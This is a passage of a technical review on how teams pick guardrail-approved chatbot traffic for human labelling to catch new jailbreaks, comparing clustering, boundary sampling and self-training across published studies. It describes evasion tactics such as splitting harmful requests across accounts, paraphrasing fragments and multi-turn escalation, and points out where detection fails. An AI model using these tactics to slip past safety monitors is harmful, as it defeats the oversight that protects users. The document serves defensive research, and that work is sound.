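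Engineers can instead cluster each week's traffic afresh and match every new centre to the most similar old one, provided their similarity exceeds a set minimum. A cluster with no match is a candidate for a new attack. It may also be a result of where k-means started, so it makes sense to run the algorithm several times and check whether the cluster reappears. Some clusters will split or merge, which under strict one-to-one matching would look like old clusters disappearing and new ones appearing. If engineers change the embedding model, they have to embed the old conversations again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

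Weekly matching can follow a cluster a long way as it drifts. A similarity of 0.95 between consecutive centres corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If the centre moved that far in the same direction every week, after five weeks it would be about 91 degrees from where it started, with a similarity of roughly zero. Each weekly match would look reliable even though the latest attacks had almost nothing in common with the first ones. Weekly matching is useful for tracing a family of attacks, but a team that only checks weekly changes may not realise how far the family has moved. Also comparing each centre with the earliest one in its chain would show the total drift.

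### Learning where to look from the labels

The rankings described so far are all fixed before anyone reads a conversation. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method that changes the ranking as labels come in. It searches only inputs that a model has confidently assigned to one class the investigator chooses, which for a guardrail would be "harmless".

The method first divides these inputs into parts, each with a description such as "contains this word and not that one". A good part contains inputs with similar features and confidence scores, differs from the other parts, and has a short description. Finding the best set of parts is intractable, so the algorithm builds one greedily. At each step it adds the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to a penalty based on those criteria, until every input is covered.

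The second stage treats the parts like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. The algorithm requests one label from each part and after that always picks the part i with the highest value of

ū(i) + √(2 log N / Nᵢ)

Here ū(i) is the average reward from part i so far, Nᵢ is the number of inputs labelled there, and N is the total across all parts. The first term is larger for parts that have already produced errors, and the second is larger for parts that reviewers have hardly examined. Each label removes an input from its part, which makes older results less informative, so the algorithm gives them less weight in both the averages and the counts. A result from when a part had 100 unlabelled inputs counts half as much once only 50 remain.

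Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections:

| Collection | Size | Source of the confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 10,000 | Removed some groups of negative sentences from training |
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 10,000 | Removed groups of sentences in the same way |
| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Trained on electronics, tested on books |
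| Pictures of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Trained only on black dogs and cats that weren't black |

They measured how evenly the errors were spread across the parts, using the same entropy formula that measures uncertainty in a classifier's scores. If all the errors are in one part, the entropy is zero. Their parts had lower entropy than k-means clusters on every collection, and about 32–37% lower than random parts of the same sizes. K-means did much worse with only the inputs' features or only the confidence scores than with both. Ordinary embedding clustering uses only features, so teams might get better clusters by also using the guardrail's score.

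The researchers allowed enough labels to check 20% of the search space. On the pictures, the algorithm soon moved away from a part containing white cats, which the model mostly classified correctly, and used more labels on white chihuahuas and brown dogs. The complete method lost less potential reward than sampling at random, choosing the inputs furthest from the training data, or choosing the inputs with the lowest confidence. The last comparison is a weak test of boundary sampling because the search space contained only predictions with confidence above 0.65, which excluded the borderline cases.

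Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors occur in clumps and that the available features distinguish those clumps from everything else. They note that if the second assumption fails, no learning algorithm can beat a blind search. Attenberg and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the first, since the errors that paid workers found had features in common. But in three of their four collections, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the errors by removing whole groups from the training data, which made clumps very likely. The fourth, a collection of Amazon reviews, is a more natural test.

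The amount of labelling is harder to reproduce for a guardrail. Labelling 20% of a million approved conversations would take 200,000 labels. A team with 5,000 clusters and 1,000 labels couldn't finish the opening round of one label per cluster, so it would need much larger clusters or some other initial ranking.

### A million conversations and a thousand labels

An invented example shows how much each part of the procedure contributes. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 approves one million conversations, and reviewers can label 1,000 of them. Of the approved conversations, 10,000 have scores from 0.3 to 0.5, and 400 of those are variants of known attacks. The approved traffic also contains 200 attacks of a new type, all with scores of 0.02.

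If the variants are evenly distributed across the band, boundary sampling finds about 40 of them. A random sample would contain 0.4 on average, about a hundredth as many. But boundary sampling never samples near 0.02, and it finds none of the new type.

A random sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one of the 200 new attacks:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Now suppose an algorithm sorts the million conversations into 5,000 clusters of 200, and the new type fills exactly one of them. Reviewers read one conversation from each of 1,000 clusters:

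| How reviewers choose what to read | Chance of finding the new type |
|---|---|
| Boundary sampling | 0% |
| Random conversations | 18% |
| Random clusters, with the new type in one cluster | 20% |
| Ranked clusters, with that cluster in the first 1,000 | 100% |
| Random clusters, with the new type scattered by topic | 18% |

Perfect clusters on their own raise the chance of finding a new attack from 18% to 20%. Reviewers read an average of 0.2 new attacks whether they choose conversations or clusters at random. Clustering helps only because they don't waste labels on a second or third attack of the same type. If they read five conversations from each of 200 random clusters, they would label repeats again, and the chance would fall to 4%.

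The ranking makes a much bigger difference, and it doesn't have to be very good. Even if it puts 999 harmless clusters above the right one, the attacks will still be found. But the ranking depends on the embedding to group the attacks together. If the 200 attacks cover 200 different topics and each ends up in a different cluster with 199 harmless conversations, the ranking would have very little information to use. A single attack rated 5 among 199 conversations rated 1 raises the cluster's average harm rating to only 1.02 and barely affects its growth. A language model describing the cluster from a sample of 20 conversations would miss the attack 90% of the time.

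Good clusters also help after the first find. A reviewer who recognises one attack in a pure cluster can open the other 199, which gives engineers plenty of examples for retraining. If the embedding had scattered the attacks, the reviewer would have one example and no obvious way to find more. The gain over random reading therefore comes from the ranking and the embedding, and grouping alone adds very little.

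### Topic or technique?

The example assumes that an embedding can place attacks that use the same exploit near each other, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain in *SoK* that a general-purpose text encoder arranges texts by topic, payload and domain, which may not match how an attack works. Ten prompts that use one jailbreak with different payloads could each end up near ordinary questions about the same subject instead of near each other.

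Damianakis and Psounis measured how much instructions help an encoder separate prompt-injection attacks by technique. They instructed the encoder to represent how a prompt is built and disregard what it asks for, then clustered the embedded attacks and compared the clusters with technique labels from their own classification. Agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, and clearly better than with the same encoder without the instruction.

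Getting halfway is encouraging, but approved traffic would be harder to cluster. The researchers clustered reusable attack templates, with the payloads removed where possible, and had no harmless conversations mixed in that could be confused with attacks. They also found that attacks usually combine several techniques, which a method that assigns each conversation to only one cluster can't represent.

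Not every embedding model can follow such an instruction. *Lend Me Your Eyes* describes a test in which a model had to decide whether a customer's message was closer to one with the same emotion or one with the same intent. A model trained with instructions nearly always followed the stated criterion, while one trained without them followed it about half the time, no better than if it had ignored the criterion. Adding a sentence about jailbreak techniques to the input of an ordinary embedding model would probably achieve nothing.

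A team could instead describe the technique in words and embed the description, which keeps the payload out of the comparison. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics from real attacks, then merged tactics whose written definitions had similar embeddings. Describing the technique is easier when the model is told that it is looking at a jailbreak. With approved traffic, it would have to identify something odd in a conversation that the guardrail classified as harmless.

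*ClusterFusion* (2025) groups texts using a language model instead of their embeddings. The model proposes groups, then assigns each text to one. People can tell the model in words what kind of groups they want. Assignment worked almost as well as it could, and most of the remaining errors came from the choice of groups. Choosing groups is the difficult part for a rare attack, because a model that proposes groups after reading a sample is unlikely to propose one for an exploit missing from it.

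The chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, may contain better information about an attack's technique than the text does. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured the difference between activations for the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. These differences formed clear clusters by type of jailbreak, even for a type that adds meaningless strings of characters that vary from prompt to prompt. But this method needs a version of the request without the jailbreak, which nobody has for an attack they haven't yet found.

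### Training an embedding to recognise divided requests

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a particularly difficult case, in which an attacker divides a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions, sends them from different accounts and combines the answers. An ordinary embedding places these questions far apart because they may be about different subjects, so Sun and colleagues trained an embedding that groups questions from the same harmful request.

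They started with 8,681 harmful requests from four public safety benchmarks and had language models divide each into fragments. In training, all the fragments of one request share a label with the complete request. For a fragment i with embedding zᵢ, the quantity that training minimises is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log [exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ_{j ≠ i} exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ)]

P(i) contains the other texts in the training batch with the same label, and the constant τ controls how strongly the closest texts dominate. The loss falls as a fragment gets closer to the rest of its own request and further from everything else. Harmless questions appear only in the denominator, so training pushes harmful fragments away from them but doesn't pull harmless questions towards each other. Performance collapsed when the researchers tried a symmetrical version.

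The finished system, TwinGate, compares each incoming request with all earlier requests, without using any information about accounts. It first uses an ordinary embedding to check for near-duplicates, and if it finds one, it repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained embedding to find the most similar earlier request and blocks the new one if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

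TwinGate caught about 77% of harmful requests that weren't in its training data and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests caught a broadly similar share of harmful ones, but wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Without a defence, an automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time. TwinGate reduced this to about 9%, or 16% when the attacker paraphrased every fragment and 18% when it had full access to the trained embedding. Replacing the trained embedding with a large off-the-shelf model gave far worse results, so most of the improvement came from the training.

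This is good evidence that an embedding can group texts by something other than topic. It is weaker evidence that an embedding can help find new exploits, because Sun and colleagues trained theirs to group fragments by their shared harmful goal, which is closer to a jailbreak's payload than to its exploit. A team could train an embedding the same way using labels for exploits, but it would only have labels for the exploits it already knew about. The experiment didn't test whether such an embedding would also group uses of an unfamiliar exploit.

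The headline figure also depends on lenient scoring, since TwinGate gets credit for catching a request if it blocks any one fragment. The first fragment always gets through because there is nothing earlier to match it with. In a stricter test with one set of fragments per request, the first block came on average at fragment 2.65, by which time the attacker had one or two answers. The data are synthetic, and all the attacks came from one framework for dividing requests. Performance fell only slightly on fragments from a language model whose output the researchers had left out of the training data, but some of that data came from another model in the same family.

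TwinGate blocks requests as they arrive and doesn't group past traffic for people to read. If a team used it to select conversations for review, a false positive rate of 0.2% would produce about 2,000 false leads per million harmless requests. That is twice the label budget in the invented example, so the reviewers would still need a ranking.

### Attacks that form no cluster

An attack that happens only once can't form a cluster, whatever embedding is used. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. K-means would put such a conversation in the nearest cluster. HDBSCAN might label it as noise, which would at least separate it from common kinds of conversation. But if 10% of a million conversations were noise, reviewers who labeled 1,000 of those at random would have only a 1% chance of reading the attack, compared with 0.1%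 if they sampled from all the conversations. Reviewers could also rank individual conversations by their distance from the training data, which doesn't require a cluster but would turn up mostly harmless oddities.

One-off attacks may be less common among the most dangerous users than this suggests. These users have long series of questions to ask, so even a universal jailbreak they never share could leave dozens of conversations in approved traffic. The conversations would have different payloads, so reviewers would see a cluster only if the embedding grouped them by exploit or shared purpose.

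## Experiments on fixed collections of data

Most experiments on choosing which examples to label use a collection that already has labels. Researchers hide the labels, use each method to choose a certain number to reveal, retrain a classifier after every round, and compare the results with random selection. The comparison is fair because every method draws on the same examples. But the collection stays fixed, with no attackers reacting to the retrained classifier and no users taking up new tasks, so these experiments can't measure how well a method handles drift. Apparently nobody has published a direct comparison of boundary sampling and embedding clustering on guardrail traffic. The closest evidence comes from content moderation and image recognition.

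### OpenAI's moderation classifier

In 2022 Markov and colleagues described a classifier that scores text for eight kinds of undesired content, including hate, violence and self-harm. Some of these were rare in OpenAI's traffic. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017%, or about one in 5,900, contained threatening hate.

To find more, the team drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored everything with the latest version of the classifier. They then chose what to label in three parallel streams:

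- prompts picked at random, to keep part of the training data representative
- prompts picked at random from those scoring above a threshold in some category
- prompts with scores closest to 0.5

Finally, they pooled the three streams and reweighted them using metadata, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 samples would get ten times the weight of a group of 100, rather than a hundred times. This stops a few large groups from filling the batch, a little like clustering but without looking at the content.

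For the main experiment, the team started two series of classifiers from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 samples of traffic and labelled about 2,000 of them. They chose these samples at random in one series and with their full selection method in the other. About 40% of the samples chosen by the full method contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

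| Category | Random selection | Full method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

The paper's claim to have captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples comes from the last row, and that ratio is the least reliable in the table. If the percentages cover all three rounds, each series had about 6,000 labels, so the random series' 0.03% is about two undesired samples. One more would have cut the ratio to about 13. The ratio for sexual content is much more reliable because it rests on roughly 90 undesired samples in the random series.

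A method with a high ratio can still miss most of the examples in the data. At a rate of 0.017%, each batch of 500,000 samples would contain about 85 with threatening hate. The full method found about 13 per round, or at most one in six. This isn't a bad result, since the labels had to cover eight categories, but a team looking for rare attacks should expect to miss most of them in any one round.

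Markov and colleagues also report that performance on rare categories improved by up to ten times, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. This metric averages precision over different levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The validation set had about 5,500 samples of traffic. If the team drew them at random, only about two would involve self-harm and one would contain threatening hate. With so few examples, ranking a single one higher could multiply the score several times.

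There is better evidence that labelled traffic is valuable in itself. When the team added 60,000 labelled traffic samples to about 159,000 public and synthetic examples, the score for self-harm rose from 0.086 to 0.621. But that experiment didn't compare ways of choosing the samples.

### Which stream earned the gain?

The team tested the three streams and the reweighting together against random selection but never tested any stream alone, so the published results don't show how much each stream contributes.

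The answer may also depend on how gain is measured. The high-scoring stream probably produced a large share of the undesired samples, because the classifier had already flagged its text as undesired. Such samples raise the ratio without revealing undesired text that the classifier had missed. The uncertain stream may have done more to improve the classifier, as uncertain headlines did for Lewis and Gale.

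The experiment didn't test clustering. Markov and colleagues didn't try selecting for diversity because they had limited computing power, and they left comparisons between strategies for later. Some subcategories still had very few undesired examples after several rounds, so the team had a language model write more. Before each release, staff also attacked the classifier by hand, looking for confident errors as the workers in *Beat the Machine* did. They found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

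The biggest problem in applying these results to jailbreaks is that jailbreaks differ from harmful content. Someone who types a hateful threat usually doesn't try to disguise it, and the threat is undesired whatever the chatbot replies. A jailbreak can consist entirely of polite, harmless-looking text. A method that finds 20 times as many threats might therefore find no more jailbreaks than random reading would.

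### When uncertain examples are worth labelling

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that uncertainty sampling often picks the kinds of example that are scarce in the training data, even though sampling bias is the main theoretical objection to boundary sampling. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has photos of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training pool but only half of the test set, so a classifier could do well on the training pool by using the background and ignoring the bird.

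| Collection | Task | Gain in accuracy over random selection | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Animal species, at new camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Is there a person in the photo? | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews | Star rating, from new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The gain was about 25 points on photos of birds with the wrong background. Uncertainty sampling picked these photos far more often than their share of the pool would predict, although nobody had flagged them.

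This worked because the team started with a model pretrained on a large collection of images. The model already had features for both birds and backgrounds, and its confidence fell when the two pointed to different answers. Without pretraining, the same kind of model did no better with uncertainty sampling than with random selection, and sometimes did worse. Many guardrails also start from pretrained language models, so confident misses may be less of a problem for them than Dasgupta's four-group example suggests.

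This result may not carry over to guardrails. One photo in 20 had the wrong background, whereas missed attacks might be one conversation in 10,000. The gain was also smallest on the only collection of text. On two further collections, of tissue samples and satellite images, the pretrained model did no better with uncertainty sampling than with random selection, and possibly worse. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that these images were too different from the ones used in pretraining. Attacks written in a code or an unusual format may cause the same problem for a guardrail.

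A year earlier, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues had reported much less encouraging results in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021). They tested a range of selection methods on five models that answer questions about photos, using four collections of up to 900,000 questions. No method consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout. The team looked at 100 of these from each of the two large collections. All of them required reading text in the photo, outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, or had several correct answers. The models couldn't learn to answer these questions and remained uncertain about them, so uncertainty sampling kept selecting them for labelling.

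Selecting examples by their embeddings didn't help. One of the methods, Core-Set, ignores the model's confidence and selects examples far from anything labelled so far. It picked the same hopeless questions because they were unlike the rest. The model learned nothing useful from them, so they continued to look different and Core-Set kept picking them.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly these questions, the selection methods became two to three times as efficient as random sampling. This supports their explanation but doesn't provide a remedy, because they needed labels for the whole pool to choose what to remove.

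Pretraining alone can't explain why the two teams got different results. One of the five question-answering models was pretrained on images and text, yet it did worse with active selection than with random selection on a small collection of sports questions. A more likely explanation is that the tasks differ in how much the label for one example helps the model with others. A photo of a land bird over water has a clear answer, and training on it helps the classifier learn to ignore backgrounds, whereas learning what one symbol on a car bonnet means doesn't help with the next symbol.

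Guardrail traffic probably contains some uncertainty that labels can reduce and some that they can't. Labeling one reworded jailbreak can help with many similar prompts. But the text of one fragment of a divided request doesn't show whether it is part of something harmful, so labeling many borderline requests like this could use up a label budget without improving the guardrail.

But both teams measured the accuracy of the retrained model, whereas a team looking for new attacks wants to find them. If a reviewer recognises an attack that the guardrail can't learn to detect, the label is still useful, because engineers may be able to solve the problem another way, as Anthropic did when it had a classifier read the prompt and the answer together.

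### Rare classes and similarity search

These experiments differ most from real traffic in how rare the examples being sought are. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) came much closer to real traffic in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*. They chose 611 kinds of image that each made up between 0.002% and 0.203% of one of three large collections, the biggest of which had 10 billion images. The ten missed attacks in the earlier worked example make up about 0.01% of approved traffic, which is within that range.

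The team compared three ways of choosing images to label. The first picked the most uncertain images, measured by entropy. The second picked the images most likely to belong to the rare class. The third, information density, multiplied entropy by similarity to the rest of the pool:

H(x) × (average cosine similarity between x and all the candidates)

This makes isolated oddities less likely to be labeled, and it would presumably do the same for a small group of attacks that resembled nothing else in the traffic.

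Coleman and colleagues ran each method in two ways. In one, it searched the whole collection. In the other, it searched only near images that already had labels:

1. Start with a few labelled examples of the rare class and a few of everything else.
2. Collect the k nearest neighbours of each labelled example, using embeddings.
3. Train a classifier and apply the selection method to those neighbours only.
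4. Label the chosen images, add their neighbours to the candidates, and go back to step 3.

With k set to 100 and 1,000 labels, the method would consider at most 100,000 of the 10 billion candidates. The restricted search still produced classifiers about as good as those from the full search and found nearly as many examples of the rare class, while reducing the computation needed for selection by a factor of up to 1,000. Each round on the largest collection took seconds on one machine, whereas the full search needed a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

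This is the best evidence here for combining the two approaches. Once reviewers have found a new exploit, they can use embeddings to find similar conversations and the guardrail's scores to help choose among them. However, the main evidence comes from images, and placing pictures of harbour seals near each other in an image embedding is easier than grouping jailbreaks by technique in a text embedding.

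The method also needs a first example. Coleman and colleagues analysed a simplified version and found that the search has two phases. It first moves from its starting examples towards the decision boundary, one neighbourhood at a time, and only then closes in quickly. The further it has to move in the first phase, the more labels it needs. An attack unlike anything reviewers have labelled could be very far away, and nothing would lead the search towards it.

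The team also tried spreading labels evenly over the embedding space without looking at the classifier's scores, which is the idea behind Core-Set. This never beat random selection. Rare classes occupy a tiny part of the pool, so a method that covers the whole pool uses almost every label elsewhere. Randomly chosen clusters also added very little in the invented example of a million conversations. Neither result is evidence against ranking clusters by growth or harm, which Coleman and colleagues didn't test.

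### Choosing attacks by disagreement

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, did work with jailbreaks, though they were building a test collection and had no traffic to search. They had language models generate multi-turn attack prompts, tried each prompt on several other models, and used automated judges to decide whether it had worked. If p is the share of all the verdicts that count as successes, the standard deviation of the verdicts is

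σ = √(p(1 − p))

The team kept a prompt if p was at least 0.75. If p was lower but σ was at least 0.2, another model revised the prompt and the team tested it again. They discarded the rest, along with any prompt that had drifted too far from the original request. They then retrained the generators on the successful prompts and repeated the process.

The second condition excludes very little, although it should pick out prompts that divide the models and judges, as a committee of classifiers would. Four models and two judges give eight verdicts, and a single success among them gives a σ of 0.33, so any prompt that worked even once qualified for revision.

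The finished collection has 10,389 prompts, and in most comparisons they succeeded more often than those in four earlier collections. The size of the lead depends on the judge. Against a small DeepSeek model, 83.3% of the prompts succeeded at the first attempt according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which put the collection 54 percentage points above the next best. According to a GPT judge, the figure was 26.6% and the lead was 3 points. People who checked a sample of that model's answers found that Llama Guard had marked 60% of the harmless ones as harmful, while the GPT judge's verdicts matched the human ones only 13% of the time. Both judges had also been used to help select the prompts, which probably favours the new collection. As with OpenAI's three streams, there was no control group of generated prompts chosen at random, so the effect of the selection rule is unknown.

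Song and colleagues also report the highest diversity score for their collection, 0.942 compared with 0.680 to 0.843 for the earlier collections. The score is the entropy of the prompts across 26 harmful topics, divided by its maximum. Most of this diversity seems to come from the starting requests, which they gathered from more than a dozen datasets and stripped of near-duplicates. The same formula, applied to their figures for nine broader topics, gives about 0.95 for the starting requests and 0.91 for the finished collection, which covers those topics slightly less evenly.

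The prompts vary much less in their exploits than in their payloads, which the topics describe. Song and colleagues sorted the prompts into seven techniques, and two of these, gradual escalation over several turns and role play, account for 91% of the collection. The diversity formula gives only about 0.51 for techniques. A guardrail trained on these prompts would be exposed to a wide range of harmful requests, but most of them would use one of two kinds of exploit.

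## An experiment on attacks that changed over ten months

Measuring drift requires dated examples. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns against training on examples newer than the test examples, since a deployed detector cannot learn from future examples. Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset for this kind of test. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, so a detector can be trained on earlier months and tested on later ones.

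### Reconstructing 2023 from votes

Privacy rules kept the team from using real providers' traffic, so it combined three public sources. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. About 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from sites such as Reddit and Discord. The team relabelled its 2,674 distinct prompts by hand and found that most weren't universal jailbreaks. The other 3,000 jailbreaks came from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted exploits up or down.

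Nobody knows how often people actually used each exploit, so the team estimated it from the votes in 188 archived copies of the site. They imagined two types of user. Novices choose exploits in proportion to their net votes, v, while experienced users follow trends and choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising, v′:

P_novice(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ  and  P_experienced(i) = v′ᵢ / Σⱼ v′ⱼ

Negative values count as zero. For each day the team drew ten exploits, choosing one of the two formulas at random with equal probability for each draw. Suppose one exploit has 900 votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine. Novices pick the second 10% of the time and experienced users pick it 90% of the time, so on average it makes up half the sample despite having a tenth of the votes.

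Each exploit that lacked a payload got a different harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. But the draw picked only 74 of the 76 exploits, so each was used about 40 times. An exploit enters this part of the dataset only on the day it received the most votes. The simulation therefore leaves out the period when a handful of people were trying it, which is when a defender would most like to find it.

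### How fast a fixed detector fell behind

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They also recorded the lowest score the detector gave any jailbreak each day, and the 28-day average of these scores fell fairly slowly. This is encouraging for boundary sampling, which copes best with drifting attacks when their scores fall slowly. But a 28-day average makes a sudden drop look gradual, so individual exploits could still have scored as harmless from the start.

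### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The main remedy in the study is self-training, in which a detector is retrained on its own predicted labels. Each week, the current detector labels the new prompts, and the team adds them to the training set as if the labels were correct and trains a new detector to replace the current one. For comparison, the team also retrains a detector every week with correct labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice.

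| Detector | True positives at 1% false positives | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The team repeated these runs ten times. The results without retraining have an error range of ±2 percentage points, so the gain is clear in the last column but could be mostly noise in the middle one.

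Self-training works here because last week's detector still catches nearly all of this week's attacks. Training on those attacks raises the detector's scores for wording that next week's attacks are likely to share. Self-training would do harm if the detector scored a new exploit as harmless, because it would train on that exploit as an example of harmless text.

Self-training worked less well when the detector started with fewer human labels. With one week of them instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3% it caught 97.3% of attacks, compared with 99.8% with correct labels. At 1% it caught 97.5%, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Retraining less often lowered this further, to 96.7% when done monthly and 96.3% when done every two months. With a full month of initial labels, monthly self-training did as well as weekly self-training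 on the final month of data.

Smaller or simpler detectors also needed human labels more. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, caught 93.5% of attacks without retraining, 94.6% after retraining on its own labels and 99.7% after retraining on correct ones. When the team kept the larger model frozen and trained only a simple classifier on top, self-training lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while correct labels raised it to 99.9%. The frozen result matters because low-compute first-stage guardrails, such as the linear probe in Anthropic's production system, resemble the frozen version more than a fully fine-tuned model.

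In the headline result, the detector reached 99.7% with no new human labels, so methods of choosing which examples to label, such as boundary sampling and clustering, could add at most 0.3 percentage points. The team could have compared these methods better using the one-week start and the smaller detectors, but it tested only with all the labels or with none.

### Retraining on the uncertain prompts alone

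To save computing time, Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector on only the prompts it classified with the least confidence. This is the part of the study closest to boundary sampling.

| Data used in weekly self-training | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Most uncertain half | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain quarter | 97.8% |
| Most uncertain tenth | 96.8% |
| None (no retraining) | 98.0% |

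This result seems to count against boundary sampling, since retraining on the uncertain half did no better than not retraining. The difference between 97.8% and 98.0% is not meaningful, given the error range on the second figure. The drop from 99.8% is more likely to be real, because repeated runs with all the data varied by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. However, the team ran the reduced versions only once.

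But the detector supplied the labels, and its labels are least reliable where it is unsure. The dataset has about 540 prompts a week. Suppose the detector mislabels five of them, all among the tenth it is least sure of. Then 0.9% of the labels are wrong when it retrains on everything, 1.9% when it retrains on the uncertain half, and 9.3% when it retrains on the uncertain tenth. Boundary sampling sends those prompts to people, who would correct most of the five. The result is a good reason not to retrain a detector on its own labels for the prompts it is least sure of, but it is very weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers labelled them.

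The team didn't try a random half of the data either, so some of the loss may come from having less data. The most useful follow-up would be to have people label the most uncertain tenth, about 54 labels a week, which even a small team could manage.

Training on difficult examples can cause problems even when the labels are correct. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of them work. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, and a separate step checks the labels. The deployed guardrail then judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less.

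On requests for help with gambling, a guardrail trained only on the 2,080 hard examples had an F-score of 90.1 out of 100. Adding 660 easy examples raised the score to 98.6. The old guardrail had missed most of these requests, so the hard examples were mostly harmful, and the guardrail trained only on them wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless prompts. Adding the easy examples lowered that to 1.5%. The paper reports a similar gap for role-play jailbreaks, with scores of 89.4 without the easy examples and 98.4 with them. But the 89.4 is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the true positive rate beside it, and the other rates in the table imply a score of about 94.

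Language models wrote these examples, so the test is more about the mix of training data than about which traffic to review. Still, it suggests a team should use uncertain cases to find mistakes, then add some easy cases from both classes before retraining.

### When analysts label the uncertain cases

Research on Android malware comes closer to testing boundary sampling under drift. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) used about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious. Wagner also worked on JailbreaksOverTime. They trained classifiers on the first year of apps. Each month, they simulated analysts labeling a fixed number of new apps, retrained the classifiers, and tested them on the following month's apps.

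Drift was much faster than in the jailbreak data. One classifier's F-score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months, and over the whole period a classifier that was never retrained missed an average of 38% of malware. With the best conventional classifier, using uncertainty sampling to label the 50 most uncertain apps a month, about 1% of the total, cut the miss rate to 16.9%. Labelling 200 a month lowered it only to 14.1%.

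In June 2014, the classifiers missed every example of a ransomware family called Mecor, which accounted for 47% of all the malware they missed. Even with 200 labels a month, uncertainty sampling didn't select a single Mecor app, and performance stayed poor for the rest of the year. This is sampling bias in real data, and Mecor corresponds to Dasgupta's neglected group.

Chen and colleagues did better by combining uncertainty with embeddings. They trained an embedding to put apps from one malware family very close together, all malware fairly close together, and harmless apps at least a distance 2m from malware. For a new app, their measure of uncertainty looks at the nearest labelled apps and adds up

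- the average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours that have the label the classifier predicted
- the average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours that have the other label
- the classifier's ordinary uncertainty, multiplied by a constant

where d is the distance to each neighbour. Say m is 0.5 and the classifier calls an app harmless. If its harmless neighbours are at a distance of 0.7 and its malicious ones at 0.4, the first two terms are 0.2 and 0.6, and the app gets a high score even if the classifier is quite sure of itself.

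This method selected Mecor apps in June, and by July the F-score had recovered from 0.83 to 0.94. With 200 labels a month, it missed 9.4% of malware over the whole test and raised fewer false alarms than the conventional classifier. About half of the improvement came from the new classifier and half from the new way of selecting apps. An earlier method, using only distance to select the apps farthest from any known family, missed 21.7% with the same number of labels, or 11.8% after its design was improved.

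A guardrail team would find these results hard to match. The simulated analysts used verdicts from VirusTotal, which collects the results of many antivirus programs, and those verdicts had had years to settle. The analysts never made mistakes, and they could name the family of an app that real analysts might not have recognised at the time. On newer apps, from 2019 to 2021, the same method still missed 27.7% with 200 labels a month, compared with 40.3% for uncertainty sampling with the best conventional classifier.

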